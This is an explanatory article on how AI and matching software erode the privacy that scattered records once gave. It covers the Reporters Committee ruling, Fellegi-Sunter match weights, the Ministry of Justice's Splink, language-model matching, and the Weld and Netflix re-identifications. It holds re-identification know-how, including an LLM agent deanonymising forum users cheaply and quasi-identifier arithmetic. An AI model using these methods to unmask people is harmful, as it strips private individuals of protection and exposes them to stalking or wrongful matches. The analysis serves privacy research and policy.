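# AI-enabled record linkage and the loss of protection through fragmented data

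## How scattered records protected people, and what linking them involves

Record linkage means deciding which records in one or more files refer to the same person, and joining them. Computer scientists usually call it entity resolution and also apply it to firms, products and addresses. Statistical offices, hospitals, police forces and marketers have practised it for decades. For most of that time the work was slow, because files sat in different buildings, names came in several spellings, and a clerk had to settle the doubtful cases. This unintentionally protected people, since information open to anyone who asked could still go unread when putting it together took more effort than it was worth. Language models and cheap matching software have reduced that effort. Separately, some governments have allowed or ordered their agencies to join files that earlier rules kept apart.

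### One person in five files

Take an invented American, Marian Holt, a 52-year-old payroll clerk at a hospital. Five organisations hold something about her.

| File | What its holder knows | What could tie it to another file |
|---|---|---|
| Tax file | Name, address, Social Security number, employer, income, two dependants | Social Security number; name with address |
| Voter registration | Name, address, date of birth, party, elections she voted in | Name with address; date of birth |
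| Court record | A drink-driving charge from 2011, under "Marion Holt" at an old address | Date of birth; a near match on the name |
| Shop loyalty account | Name, mobile number, email address, six years of purchases | Name; mobile number; email address |
| Forum posts | A user name, and four years of posts about giving up alcohol, with passing mentions of payroll work, a hospital, twin daughters and a flood in her town | Nothing directly; job, employer, family and town in combination |

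The tax office knows what she earns but nothing about her drinking. The forum's owner knows that one of its users relapsed last winter and is looking for another job, but not who that user is. Only someone with all five files knows that the payroll clerk at a particular address faced a drink-driving charge in 2011, relapsed last winter, buys sleeping tablets every three weeks and plans to leave her employer.

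A direct identifier, such as a Social Security number or a full name with an address, identifies one person by itself. Marian's job, employer, town and birth date are quasi-identifiers. None of them identifies her alone, but each reduces the number of people she could be, and a hospital is unlikely to employ two payroll clerks with twin daughters. American health-privacy rules restrict both kinds of identifier. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk* (Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2015) describes one way for a hospital to comply, which is to remove or coarsen 18 attributes. For example, the hospital removes names, puts all ages of 90 and over in a single group, and keeps only the first three digits of ZIP codes. The US standards institute NIST, in *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, uses "de-identification" for any process that removes the association between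 identifying data and the person. Re-identification is the reverse, finding out who an unnamed record or account belongs to.

Joining files also makes it easier to re-identify the people in them. The National Academies' *Federal Statistics, Multiple Data Sources, and Privacy Protection* (2017) gives the example of a survey of college graduates that a statistical office links to university records and later work histories. Even if the office deleted every name, address, birth date, university and employer, the linked records might still contain enough detail to single people out.

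### The Reporters Committee case

The protection that scattered records gave people got its name in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI had compiled rap sheets, or criminal-history summaries, on more than 24 million people from reports sent in by police and other agencies. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the sheets on four members of the Medico family. A Pennsylvania commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the sheets on three of the four after they died. It refused to release anything on the fourth, Charles Medico, although the journalists wanted only entries that were already matters of public record.

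The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records on request, with exceptions. One of these, Exemption 7(C), covers law-enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to cause an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy. The journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in events that had happened in public, and the court of appeals largely agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in the government's favor, though two justices did not join Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion.

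Stevens began by observing that almost every fact about a person is known to somebody. Hardly anyone would have privacy if it required total secrecy, so he asked how far a fact had spread and who controlled its spread. A diligent searcher could in principle rebuild a rap sheet by hand from courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country. A summary on one computer makes that search unnecessary, a difference Stevens thought "vast". He took the FBI's spending as evidence, since nobody would have paid to index these entries if they had already been freely available. Forgetting also mattered in an earlier case about Air Force cadets, where the Court had recognised a privacy interest in disciplinary summaries once posted on 40 squadron notice boards, since most readers might have forgotten them. By contrast, the FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80.

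The Court therefore made a rule for the whole category of cases in which the subject is a private citizen and the government merely holds the compilation. In these cases, the privacy interest is at its highest, and release would tell the public almost nothing about how the government behaves. Medico stood to lose "practical obscurity", a phrase from the U.S. Department of Justice's brief, which applied it to widely scattered records. It is the protection people have when information about them is available but too laborious to find and assemble. One definition in InterPARES Trust's archival terminology includes both a very high cost of compiling the information and a low likelihood that the public will do it. For example, Marian's employer may read her 2011 charge at the courthouse, but would first have to guess the county, the year and the spelling.

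Despite its broad language, the ruling covers only what the government must give to outsiders. It leaves the government free to compile records and use them. The FBI went on exchanging rap sheets with police forces and courts, and Congress had already given banks, the securities industry and nuclear licensees access to them. In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), the Court had let New York keep a central computer file of everyone with a prescription for certain drugs, though it acknowledged that such files threaten privacy. Stevens also noted that privacy under the Freedom of Information Act is a different question from privacy under the Constitution.

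Justice Samuel Alito later applied the idea to constitutional law in a concurring opinion in *US v. Jones* (2012). Police had tracked a man's car by GPS for four weeks, and the majority held that this was a search because officers had physically attached a device to the car. Alito agreed with the result but thought the attachment was trivial. He wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following a car for a month would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft. At the oral argument, he had said that most of the privacy people enjoyed came simply from "the difficulty of traveling around and gathering up information" (quoted in Blackman, *From United States v. Jones*, 2011).

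### Right and wrong matches

The Supreme Court mentioned in passing that FBI rap sheets sometimes include information about other people with similar names. Such an error is called a false match, in which two people's records are joined as if they belonged to one person. If another Marian Holt in the next county has a fraud conviction, a poorly designed program will attach it to the payroll clerk's record. Matching software guards against this by weighing agreements (same birth date) against disagreements (different spelling, different address) and declaring a match only when the resulting score is above some threshold.

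Two measures describe how accurately software links records. Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the software finds. Suppose 1,000 people appear in both of two files, and a program declares 800 matches, of which 760 are correct. Its precision is 95 per cent and its recall 76 per cent, and 40 of its matches attach a record to the wrong person. A stricter threshold for declaring a match would reduce those 40 errors but would also lose some of the 760 correct matches. A researcher calculating averages can often tolerate a few wrong matches, but someone could lose a job because of one, so a single accuracy figure means little without knowing how the matches will affect the people in them.

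Matching gets harder as the candidate pool grows, that is, the set of people or records searched for a match. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that with two candidates, one of them correct, a coin toss finds the right one half the time, but picking one person out of 10,000 takes a far stronger method. If most of the people sought are not in the pool at all, most confident answers will be wrong, however well the program ranks its candidates.

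### What linking costs

People link records when the result is worth more to them than the work. Wan and colleagues turned this into a small model. A publisher releases a record without a name. A recipient would gain an amount L by attaching the right name, succeeds with probability π, and pays c for the attempt whether it works or not. The recipient tries only if

L × π > c

The publisher can lower π by making the record less precise, for example by giving an age band instead of an exact age. The model assumes the recipient wants money, but the inequality still holds for a stalker or an agency under political orders if L stands for whatever they want instead.

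We can split c into what access, matching and checking each require. Access means getting the files, which may require a fee, a journey to a courthouse, a warrant or an act of parliament. Matching means finding the records that might belong to the same person. Checking means making sure that the best candidate is the right one.

When c, the cost of an attempt, falls, people make attempts they would once have thought hopeless. If a name is worth $100 and an attempt costs $50, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than even. At $2, a chance just above one in fifty is enough. Wan and colleagues saw this in their case study, which set c at $4 a record, roughly the price of using an online data broker. Under the publisher's best policy, the recipient still had reason to try a significant fraction of the records, though few attempts would succeed. The model assumes that a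 failed attempt yields nothing, but in practice the person making it may not notice the failure, which produces a false match. *Using game theory to thwart multistage privacy intrusions when sharing data*, which presents a later model of the same kind, points out that an attacker can only estimate the chance of success because the attacker does not know the values the other side has hidden.

In 2015 Wan and colleagues complained, fairly at the time, that alarm about re-identification rested on what was possible rather than what was probable. They knew of little evidence that anyone did it except to show that it could be done. Artificial intelligence makes the lack of past cases less reassuring because it lowers two of the three costs, matching and checking. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue and interpret text. An AI agent is a language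 model with tools that let it search the web, query databases and act on what it finds over many steps without a person directing each one. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 a profile for an agent that read a summary of someone's posts, searched for candidates and weighed the evidence, which could take a human investigator hours. By their account, a skilled investigator would have spotted the same clues, but the agent did the work at a lower price. Wan and colleagues used $4 as the cost of a lookup in orderly lists of names and demographics. About the same amount now pays for an attempt to identify Marian from her forum posts, the hardest of her five files.

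Laws and institutions determine who can access records, so a more capable language model does not by itself open a tax file. Where two agencies both hold Social Security numbers, matching was easy long before AI, and only rules or habits kept the files apart. When the Medico case was before the court of appeals, the dissenting judge, Kenneth Starr, listed what federal agencies already had in the 1980s: birth certificates, marriage licences and divorce decrees in veterans' and Social Security files, and data on millions of home mortgages at the housing department. The main legal barrier is purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. Removing that rule would end the protection even without any advance in software. Published statistics can also be protected by a technical barrier, differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit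 mathematically how much one person's data can change the published result.

The law makes some files very easy to obtain. Reynolds notes in *The 'paradox' of publicly available data* that Oregon's privacy statute and California's Delete Act both exclude publicly available information from their definitions of personal data, while the EU's definition does not. A data broker that copied Marian's court record while it was public can keep selling it after a judge has expunged the original. People also grant access themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses personal assistants with broad access to a user's data, which may carry information from a context where it belongs into one where it doesn't. If Marian lets an assistant read both her work email and her forum messages, the separation between them no longer stops it from linking the two.

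### What separation costs

Keeping records apart does harm too. A man who claims the same benefit in two districts under two spellings of his name goes unnoticed if the districts never compare lists. A hospital that cannot find a patient's earlier file may prescribe a drug she is allergic to. An epidemiologist who suspects that a workplace chemical causes cancer needs to link employment histories to death records, which are usually in separate files. Rap sheets exist because detectives and sentencing judges need a person's criminal record from every state.

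Keeping records separate can also shield the powerful. The National Academies quote a 1973 federal report, a forerunner of the US Privacy Act, which argued that independent researchers need access to personal data because the institutions that hold most of it "wield considerable power in our society". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the 1989 case, complains that requesters must now show that documents would reveal something about the government's conduct, which is hard to do without the documents. The Associated Press sued for the clemency petition of John Walker Lindh, an American who had fought for the Taliban, and lost on privacy grounds. Scattered court files also cost ordinary litigants money. An article in the National Law Review describes lawyers working through separate state and federal systems, each with its own login, while clients of limited means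 pay for the time.

These are good arguments, but they support different kinds of linking. The epidemiologist needs joined records but doesn't need names after the records are joined. The Privacy Act accordingly relaxes its limits on matching for statistics and research that lead to no decision about an identifiable person. Catching the double claimant or treating the allergic patient requires identifying the person, which brings the risk of a false match.

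Scattered records never protected everyone equally. The 1973 report found little to stop "anyone with enough time, money, or perseverance" from learning a great deal about identifiable people in surveys and experiments. An insurer fighting a large claim, or a rich man's divorce lawyer, could always hire an investigator. Obscurity protected people like Marian, whom nobody thought worth a week of an investigator's time, much more than it protected anyone with a wealthy enemy. Still, the expense tended to limit long investigations to important cases. As Alito wrote in *Jones*, only an investigation of unusual importance could have justified a month of surveillance by hand. When a search costs a few dollars, expense no longer sets that limit, and a jealous former husband can afford to gather information that once required a police budget.

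## Splink and language-model matching: linking files that share no identifier

No shared number connects Marian Holt's voter registration to her court record, but both give her name and date of birth. Statisticians worked out how to join files on details like these in the 1960s, and for decades the method required large computers and many clerks. The UK Ministry of Justice now offers a free program, Splink, that can apply it to a million records on a laptop. Splink doesn't contain a language model, but language models help with records that it handles badly, such as names in another alphabet or facts in free text.

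### What the ministry links

Courts, prisons and probation offices each keep their own case records. Some of these files share identifiers, but not consistently or reliably enough for linking at scale, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Data First (Splink)*. Names and birth dates are unreliable too, because people give aliases and clerks make typing errors. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, which describes how the department uses Splink, lists six source systems with about 66 million records in total. They include 20.9 million records from the family courts, 19.6 million from the magistrates' courts, 2.4 million from probation and 2.2 million from prisons.

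Before Splink, analysts linked these files with fixed rules, such as requiring the same name and birth date, and could wait up to a year for the result. Fixed rules miss many true matches, and a long list of them is hard to manage. The ministry tested the free packages then available, found that none could handle tens or hundreds of millions of records, and wrote its own.

It now refreshes the linked data every week so that analysts can study, for example, how long cases take to move between courts. Other uses concern particular people. Court staff use Splink to find the probation records of someone who is about to be sentenced. A pilot project called Core Person Record gives each person a single identifier across the criminal courts, prisons and probation. In another pilot, in Essex, Splink finds the police reference numbers of people on probation. The probation service sends those numbers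 to the police every day to check whether any of them have been arrested.

The ministry already held all six files and needed no data-sharing agreement to join them. Matching was the hard part, so better software was enough to bring the files together. The ministry calls the weekly lookup table "fully anonymised" because it leaves out names, but the table includes each record's number in its source system. "Pseudonymous" is more accurate, because anyone who can also open the source system can use that number to find the name.

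Anyone can download the same code, and the Ministry of Justice's *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage* lists some of its users. The Office for National Statistics used Splink for the 2021 census, and the Ministry of Defence uses it to check applicants for veterans' cards. Lewisham Council in London used it to find more than 500 additional families entitled to free school meals and enrolled them automatically. Gateshead Council is using it to build a "single view of debt". The software links a million records on a laptop in about a minute, and an older Ministry of Justice account reports linking around 15 million records in less than an hour.

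### From raw files to one person

The Ministry of Justice (2026) describes a weekly linkage run on rented Amazon servers, which begins with cleaning the data. Programs put dates into one format, check postcodes, split full names into parts and add a phonetic code so that surnames that sound alike can match despite different spellings. Staff also look for placeholder values, such as 1 January for an unknown birthday or "unknown" for a missing postcode, which could make many unrelated people appear to share a birthday or postcode.

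The next problem is the number of comparisons. Checking every magistrates' court record against every probation record would mean comparing 47 trillion pairs. Blocking avoids this by comparing only records that share some value, such as a birth date. But a typing error in the birth date puts two records of the same person into different blocks, so the program never compares them. Users therefore combine several blocking rules, perhaps one on birth date and another on surname with postcode. Wang, Zheng and Yang (2026) point out in *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* that even a very capable language model cannot recover a match in the later stages if blocking has already separated the two records.

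Splink then scores each remaining pair field by field and links those that score above the threshold. Clustering then groups all records connected by a chain of links and gives them one person number. The ministry publishes person numbers at three thresholds for analysts to choose from. Decisions about individuals usually need a stricter threshold and more manual checking.

### The arithmetic of a match

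The scoring method comes from two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics. In 1969 Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, asked how much each agreement or disagreement should count. Their answer needs two probabilities for every field:

- m is the chance that the field agrees if the two records belong to the same person.
- u is the chance that it agrees if they belong to different people.

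The Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Typing errors, nicknames and house moves lower m. A field with few possible values has a high u: two strangers have the same sex about half the time, but rarely the same birth date. The evidence from an agreement, in bits, is

weight = log₂(m/u)

and the evidence from a disagreement is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each additional bit doubles the odds that the records match.

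Suppose two files each list the same million people. There are 10¹² possible pairs and a million true matches, so a random pair has about a one-in-a-million chance of being a match. Raising that chance to even odds takes about 19.9 bits of evidence.

| Field | m | u | Bits if it agrees | Bits if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.6 | −4.3 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1/30,000 | +14.8 | −5.1 |
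| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |

If surname and birth date agree, the pair has 22.4 bits, 2.5 more than it needs for even odds, and the probability of a match is about 85 per cent. If first name also agrees, the probability rises to about 99.8 per cent.

These percentages come from counting pairs. Of the 10¹² pairs, about 167,000 pairs of strangers and about 920,000 true pairs agree on surname and birth date. Requiring the same first name as well leaves about 1,700 pairs of strangers and 830,000 true pairs. Precision is then excellent, but recall is only 83 per cent, because the other 170,000 people have an error or a change in at least one field.

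Software can recover many of them by treating a near match, such as "Marion" for "Marian", as a separate category with its own m and u. It can also give rare names more weight. With m at 0.95, agreement on a surname that one person in 100 has carries a weight of 6.6 bits, and agreement on one that only one in 100,000 has carries 16.5. If a name is missing from either record, Fellegi and Sunter give the comparison a weight of zero.

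Fellegi and Sunter classified each pair of records as a link, a non-link or a possible link. Possible links went to clerks for "expensive manual linkage operations", so the best rule sent them the fewest pairs without exceeding the error rates chosen in advance.

Splink estimates m and u without any pairs that a person has labelled. For u, it uses random pairs, which are nearly all of different people and so show how often each field agrees by coincidence. For m, it starts with a guess, scores the pairs, uses those scores to improve the guess, and repeats until the values settle. This saves labour but leaves the ministry without a set of known matches to check the results against. Its staff label samples by hand, and on one such sample Splink was more accurate than the old rules. But the ministry does not regard these labels as the truth, since a person comparing two records can't be certain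 either. The ministry gives no overall error rate.

### What language models add

String comparison, the usual way of scoring names in this method, measures how many characters two names share. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, shows how this can mislead. On a common similarity measure, "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97, though they are probably two people, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50. Language models learn from text that often uses Bob and Robert for the same man, and gives Russian and Arabic names next to their English spellings.

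Dasanaike's program, EnsembleLink, uses this knowledge without training on labelled pairs. A language model converts each record into a list of numbers, so records with similar meanings have similar numbers. The program picks the 30 nearest candidates by meaning and another 30 by shared runs of letters. It then ranks them with several scoring methods, giving more weight to methods that agree more often with the rest. It needs no blocking, so one wrong birth date doesn't rule out a match.

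For ordinary records this added very little. Dasanaike took North Carolina voters who had moved house between 2023 and 2025 and looked for them among a million voters by name and birth year alone. Splink, EnsembleLink and two other programs all linked nearly everyone correctly. A harder version was closer to most real searches, in which some of the people sought are missing from the file. One voter in five had no true match, and Splink did better than EnsembleLink when every program used a standard cutoff, with no labelled data to tune it.

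The differences appeared when the records were messier. Splink handled spelling errors, nicknames and missing middle names, but it failed when someone had swapped the first and last names or entered the full name in one field with the surname first. When Dasanaike linked names in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian or Spanish to their English forms, Splink found few of the matches and EnsembleLink found many. Splink found almost none when linking whole paragraphs, such as summaries of bills to the bills themselves.

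A language model can also read two records and decide whether they match. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) collected 755,540 labelled pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and lists of politicians, and tested programs on samples of at most 9,800 pairs. Pairs of people made up 38 per cent of the full collection. A rule-based program scored 91.3 per cent on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the best language model, GPT-4o, scored 99.0 per cent.

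These scores overstate how well the programs performed, because a third of the pairs were automatic matches that followed from earlier decisions, and a program that answered "same" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The errors on pairs that did not match are more informative. The rule-based program wrongly joined about 62 per cent of these pairs, and GPT-4o about 4 per cent. In one case, two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons had the same name but different fathers and different national identity numbers. The rule-based program scored them at 0.98, close to a certain match. Its operators had set a low threshold, which produces more false matches, because they wanted to catch every possible match and let analysts discard the wrong ones.

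Language models can also miss true matches. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, invented 12,200 bank customers, some of them versions of people on the British and EU sanctions lists, and gave the resulting alerts to three models that a bank could run itself. A rule that compared birth dates sent 24.4 innocent customers in every 1,000 to an investigator, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. But the models cleared about 2 per cent of the sanctioned people who had raised an alert. After Huyut excluded 21 customers whose birth dates he had generated wrongly, the date rule missed none of the remaining 1,097 sanctioned people. One model wrongly cleared 21 of them, in 18 cases because it took the birth dates to conflict, although it had been given the bank's written policy of overlooking small errors in dates.

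Much of the other research on matching with language models gives little evidence about matching people. Smith and colleagues found that the standard tests consist largely of online products and academic publications, usually from a few sources with similar columns. Part of Dasanaike's comparison also used companies, products and papers. People can be harder to tell apart than products, since two brothers may share a surname, an address and an initial, while a product listing may include a model number. High accuracy in matching cameras or journal articles is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in matching court records.

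### What the hard cases cost

Using a language model to compare every pair would be wasteful, so a sensible user sends it only the pairs that Splink leaves undecided. For the same two files of a million people, blocking on birth date reduces 10¹² pairs to about 33 million. If Splink leaves 1 per cent of those undecided, and each takes 300 tokens (words or parts of words) to describe, the model has to process 333,000 pairs, or 100 million tokens.

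*In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) gives prices of $0.15 per million tokens for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, and about two cents per comparison for human workers hired online. The table uses these prices.

| Who compares the pairs | Pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no blocking | 10¹² | $45 million |
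| Language model, after blocking | 33 million | $1,500 |
| Language model, undecided pairs only | 333,000 | $15 |
| Online workers, undecided pairs only | 333,000 | $6,700 |
| Clerks at one minute a pair, undecided pairs only | 333,000 | about 5,500 hours |

The clerks' 5,500 hours are about three years' work for one person. The $15 is a low estimate because it covers only the input text, and detailed instructions would add to it. The bank policy in Huyut's experiment was 291 words long, which would use up the 300 tokens before either record was included. The user also has to pay for the text a model produces when it reasons at length before answering. But even at a hundred times the price, the bill would be $1,500.

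Running a model privately can be slow. The most accurate model that Smith and colleagues ran on their own hardware took about 70 seconds a pair. Processing 333,000 pairs one at a time would take some 6,500 hours, longer than the clerks, though several machines could share the work. Dasanaike's program was much quicker, matching 1,000 records against a million in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, matching a million records would take about a week.

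Researchers are also reducing the number of questions they put to the model. Fu and colleagues give it small groups of records to sort instead of single pairs. In their example, sorting eight records this way takes five requests instead of 13. In *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025), Li, Galimov and colleagues sent only the hard cases to a language model, which cut the text it had to process by 48 to 65 per cent with little loss of accuracy. They matched names in news and web pages to Wikipedia articles, so the saving could differ for personal records.

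All these prices apply only when someone already has both files in orderly columns. Finding the owner of an anonymous forum account is a different task and costs dollars per person, while each comparison here costs a small fraction of a cent.

### How wrong joins multiply

Low error rates still produce many errors when a program compares millions of pairs. Blocking on birth date leaves 33 million pairs of records, and in about 32 million of them the two records belong to different people. If a matcher wrongly links one in a thousand of those, it creates about 32,000 false matches. Without blocking, an error rate of one in a million would create a million false matches, as many as there are true ones.

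Sending the undecided pairs to a language model doesn't remove the problem. If nearly all 333,000 were pairs of different people and the model wrongly joined 4 per cent, as GPT-4o did in the sanctions test, it would make about 13,000 false matches. Newer models may do better, but undecided pairs are by definition those in which two people's records look similar.

Clustering can then turn one mistake into many. Suppose the software has correctly grouped six records of Marian Holt and, separately, six of her namesake in the next county. One false link between the groups merges all 12 records into one person and creates 36 false pairs. The groups can merge even if their records don't resemble each other, because an entry for "M. Holt" with no birth date might link to both. Wang and colleagues describe how such errors spread when software strictly applies the rule that if A matches B and B matches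 C, then A matches C.

The Ministry of Justice watches for clusters that suddenly grow, which can signal an error in the source data. This helps when a placeholder date has merged hundreds of strangers, but a cluster of 12 records that should have been two clusters of six would be much harder to notice. Because of such an error, a court could see a stranger's probation history when deciding a sentence, or the probation service could link an arrest to the wrong person.

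### Whose records go wrong

Mistakes of this kind affect some groups more than others. Fellegi and Sunter's formulas already included the chance that a person's name differs between two files because it changed, even though both records are correct. If Marian changed her surname when she married, her old and new records still agree on first name and birth date, but the surname now counts against a match. With the illustrative weights above, the probability of a match falls from 99.8 per cent to about 12 per cent. In countries where women usually take a husband's name and men keep theirs, women will therefore be harder to link. The same is true of trans people who have changed their first names and of people who have changed their names to escape a violent partner, although people in the second group may want to be hard to link.

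Families run the opposite risk, of false matches. The method assumes that coincidences are independent, so that two different people with the same surname are no more likely than any other two to have the same address. This is untrue of relatives. Marian's twin daughters have the same surname, birth date and address. If address has an m of 0.7 and a u of one in 100,000, the formula gives a probability of more than 99.99 per cent that the twins are one person, even though their first names differ. Users can add a rule for twins, and need to take similar care with fathers and sons who have the same name, and with unrelated people in hostels or shared houses.

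Software that gives every surname the same weight overstates the evidence from common ones. In a community where a third of people share a surname, agreement on it is worth about 1.5 bits, so the standard weight of 7.6 bits would overstate the odds of a match more than sixtyfold. Splink can adjust for how common a name is. Placeholder birthdays cause a similar problem for people whose births were never registered, since officials may record all of them as born on 1 January.

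In Huyut's experiment, ordinary name-matching software found every sanctioned person whose name appeared exactly as on the list. It found 90.5 per cent when a Cyrillic name appeared in Turkish spelling, and only 69 per cent when an Arabic name did, as when Abd al-Rahman became Abdurrahman. Adding a language model's measure of similarity raised those figures to 96 and 74 per cent. In sanctions screening, a missed match lets a listed person through. If a council used the same software to find families entitled to free school meals, a missed match would leave a child without them.

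In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They asked it in Marathi whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. It recognised 35.1 per cent of the true pairs when both names were in Latin script, but only 8.5 per cent when both were in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. In both scripts it was right about nearly all the pairs of different people, so almost all its errors were missed matches. The pairs were hard and the model is small by current standards, so the figures are a poor guide to how the best models would perform.

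Much of the problem was that the model's threshold for accepting a match was wrong for Devanagari. Adding a constant to its scores raised its average accuracy across true and false pairs from 52.5 to 87.9 per cent. A single threshold for everyone can therefore treat groups very differently even when the scores rank their records well. Training can also help. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, first taught a model how Indian names are built and then trained it to match them.

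The Ministry of Justice lists unequal accuracy between groups as a key risk of Splink. It argues that Splink makes the problem no worse than earlier methods did, but its record includes no error rates by group. When somebody notices a wrong link, staff can enter a correction that prevents it from recurring. Splink has no separate complaints procedure because, the ministry says, it makes no decisions about individuals. Anyone who finds a stranger's history in their file therefore has to complain to the part of the justice system that used it.

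## The Massachusetts and Netflix data sets: what re-identification showed before language models

Splink works on files that still contain names. Many organisations remove the names before they publish a file or give it to researchers, and assume that nobody can then tell whose records are in it. Two attacks showed that this assumption can be wrong, though people often cite them for more than they proved. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student at MIT, found the governor of Massachusetts in a hospital file using his postcode, birth date and sex. About ten years later Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, at the University of Texas, matched accounts on a public film site to Netflix records that had no names.

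### Governor Weld's hospital record

The Group Insurance Commission bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees and held records on about 135,000 employees and family members. It believed that removing the names made the data anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Each record still had nearly a hundred fields, including diagnosis, medication, ZIP code, birth date and sex.

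Sweeney paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which gave each voter's name and address along with three details that also appeared in the medical records: ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney (2002) recounts in *k-anonymity* that six people on the list had Governor William Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Matching the two files on these details therefore attached Weld's name to his diagnoses and prescriptions.

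The epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, objected that the voter list was incomplete, with 54,805 names, about 55 per cent of the city's population. An unregistered man in the same ZIP code might have had the same birth date as Weld, and the hospital record could have been his. Barth-Jones estimated that 150 to 174 men of Weld's age lived there, which gave a chance of only 62 to 66 per cent that none of the others shared his birthday.

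This calculation overstates the doubt because it counts every man of that age as a possible match, even though the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. By Barth-Jones's own estimate, about 35 per cent of adults in Cambridge were not on the list. That leaves about 61 of the 174 men, and the chance that none of them had Weld's birthday is about 85 per cent.

Still, 85 per cent leaves some doubt, and Barth-Jones is right that Weld was an unusually easy target. In May 1996 he collapsed in front of an audience at a degree ceremony, and newspapers reported which hospital he went to, what tests he had, and that he left the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone with the hospital file could have looked for those details without using the voter list. Powar and Beresford, in *SoK* (2023), add that Sweeney had chosen Weld in advance and could establish that he was in both files.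 A stranger looking for Marian Holt would not know whether she had been in hospital.

### How many people three facts single out

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that the combination of ZIP code, sex and full birth date was probably unique for 87 per cent of Americans. Census tables do not give birth dates, so she used the number of people in each age group by ZIP code. For ages 19 to 24, for example, there are 4,380 possible combinations of birth date and sex (365 days × 6 years × 2 sexes). If no more than 4,380 people in that age group lived in a ZIP code, she counted all of them as likely to be unique.

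This rule counts too many people as unique. If 4,380 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, some combinations get two or three people and others get none. Only about 37 per cent of the people would have a combination to themselves.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, allowed for such coincidences. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in a ZIP code, the expected share whose birthday nobody else in the group has is

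(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

This gave 61 per cent of Americans in 1990 and 63 per cent in 2000. Golle could not explain the difference from Sweeney's 87 per cent because he lacked details of her method, but her counting rule probably accounts for much of it.

Less precise birth dates protect people far better. Golle's figure for 2000 fell from 63 to 4.2 per cent with only the month and year of birth, and to 0.2 per cent with only the year. Officials wrote the US health-privacy rules (HIPAA) with Sweeney's findings in mind. Under the standard method, a hospital must cut birth dates to the year and shorten ZIP codes. Sweeney later told a government advisory committee that someone could identify about 0.04 per cent of people from their year of birth, shortened ZIP code and sex.

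### Unique is not the same as named

A person who is the only one in a file with a certain combination of details may share that combination with people outside the file. Even someone whose combination is unique in the population may not appear in any file that includes names.

Suppose 200 women share Marian's ZIP code and birth year, and 130 of them are registered to vote. A hospital publishes the records of 20 of the 200, with birth dates but no names. Someone buys the voter list and names a patient whenever exactly one voter has her birth date. If birthdays and registration are random, the average result is as follows.

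| Of the 20 hospital records | Number |
|---|---|
| No other patient in the file has the same birth date (unique in the sample) | 19 |
| None of the other 199 women has the same birth date (unique in the population) | 12 |
| Exactly one voter has the birth date, so the record gets a name | 11 |
| The name is right | 9 |

About seven of the 19 patients who look unique in the hospital file share a birthday with a woman who is not in the file. Two of the 11 names are wrong because, in each case, the patient is not registered but another woman with the same birthday is. The person doing the matching can't tell which two are wrong. A newspaper could report that 95, 60 or 45 per cent of these patients are "identifiable", depending on which row of the table it used.

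Sweeney's team later ran a test whose results could be checked. Volunteers in the Personal Genome Project had put their DNA and health details online, many of them without a name. According to Schneier's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 of the 1,130 profiles the team reviewed gave birth date, sex and ZIP code. The team put names to 241 of the 579, or 42 per cent, using voter lists and other public records. The Personal Genome Project confirmed that 97 per cent of the names were right if nicknames counted as correct. *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's AboutMyInfo project, puts the share of correct names at 84 to 97 per cent. Precision was therefore high even though the lists were incomplete.

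### Hiding people in groups

Sweeney proposed k-anonymity as a defence. A published table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k records. A hospital can achieve this by making values coarser, such as by replacing birth dates with birth years, and by deleting values that are still too rare. If k is 5, anyone who looks for Marian by age, sex and postcode will find at least five records that fit her equally well.

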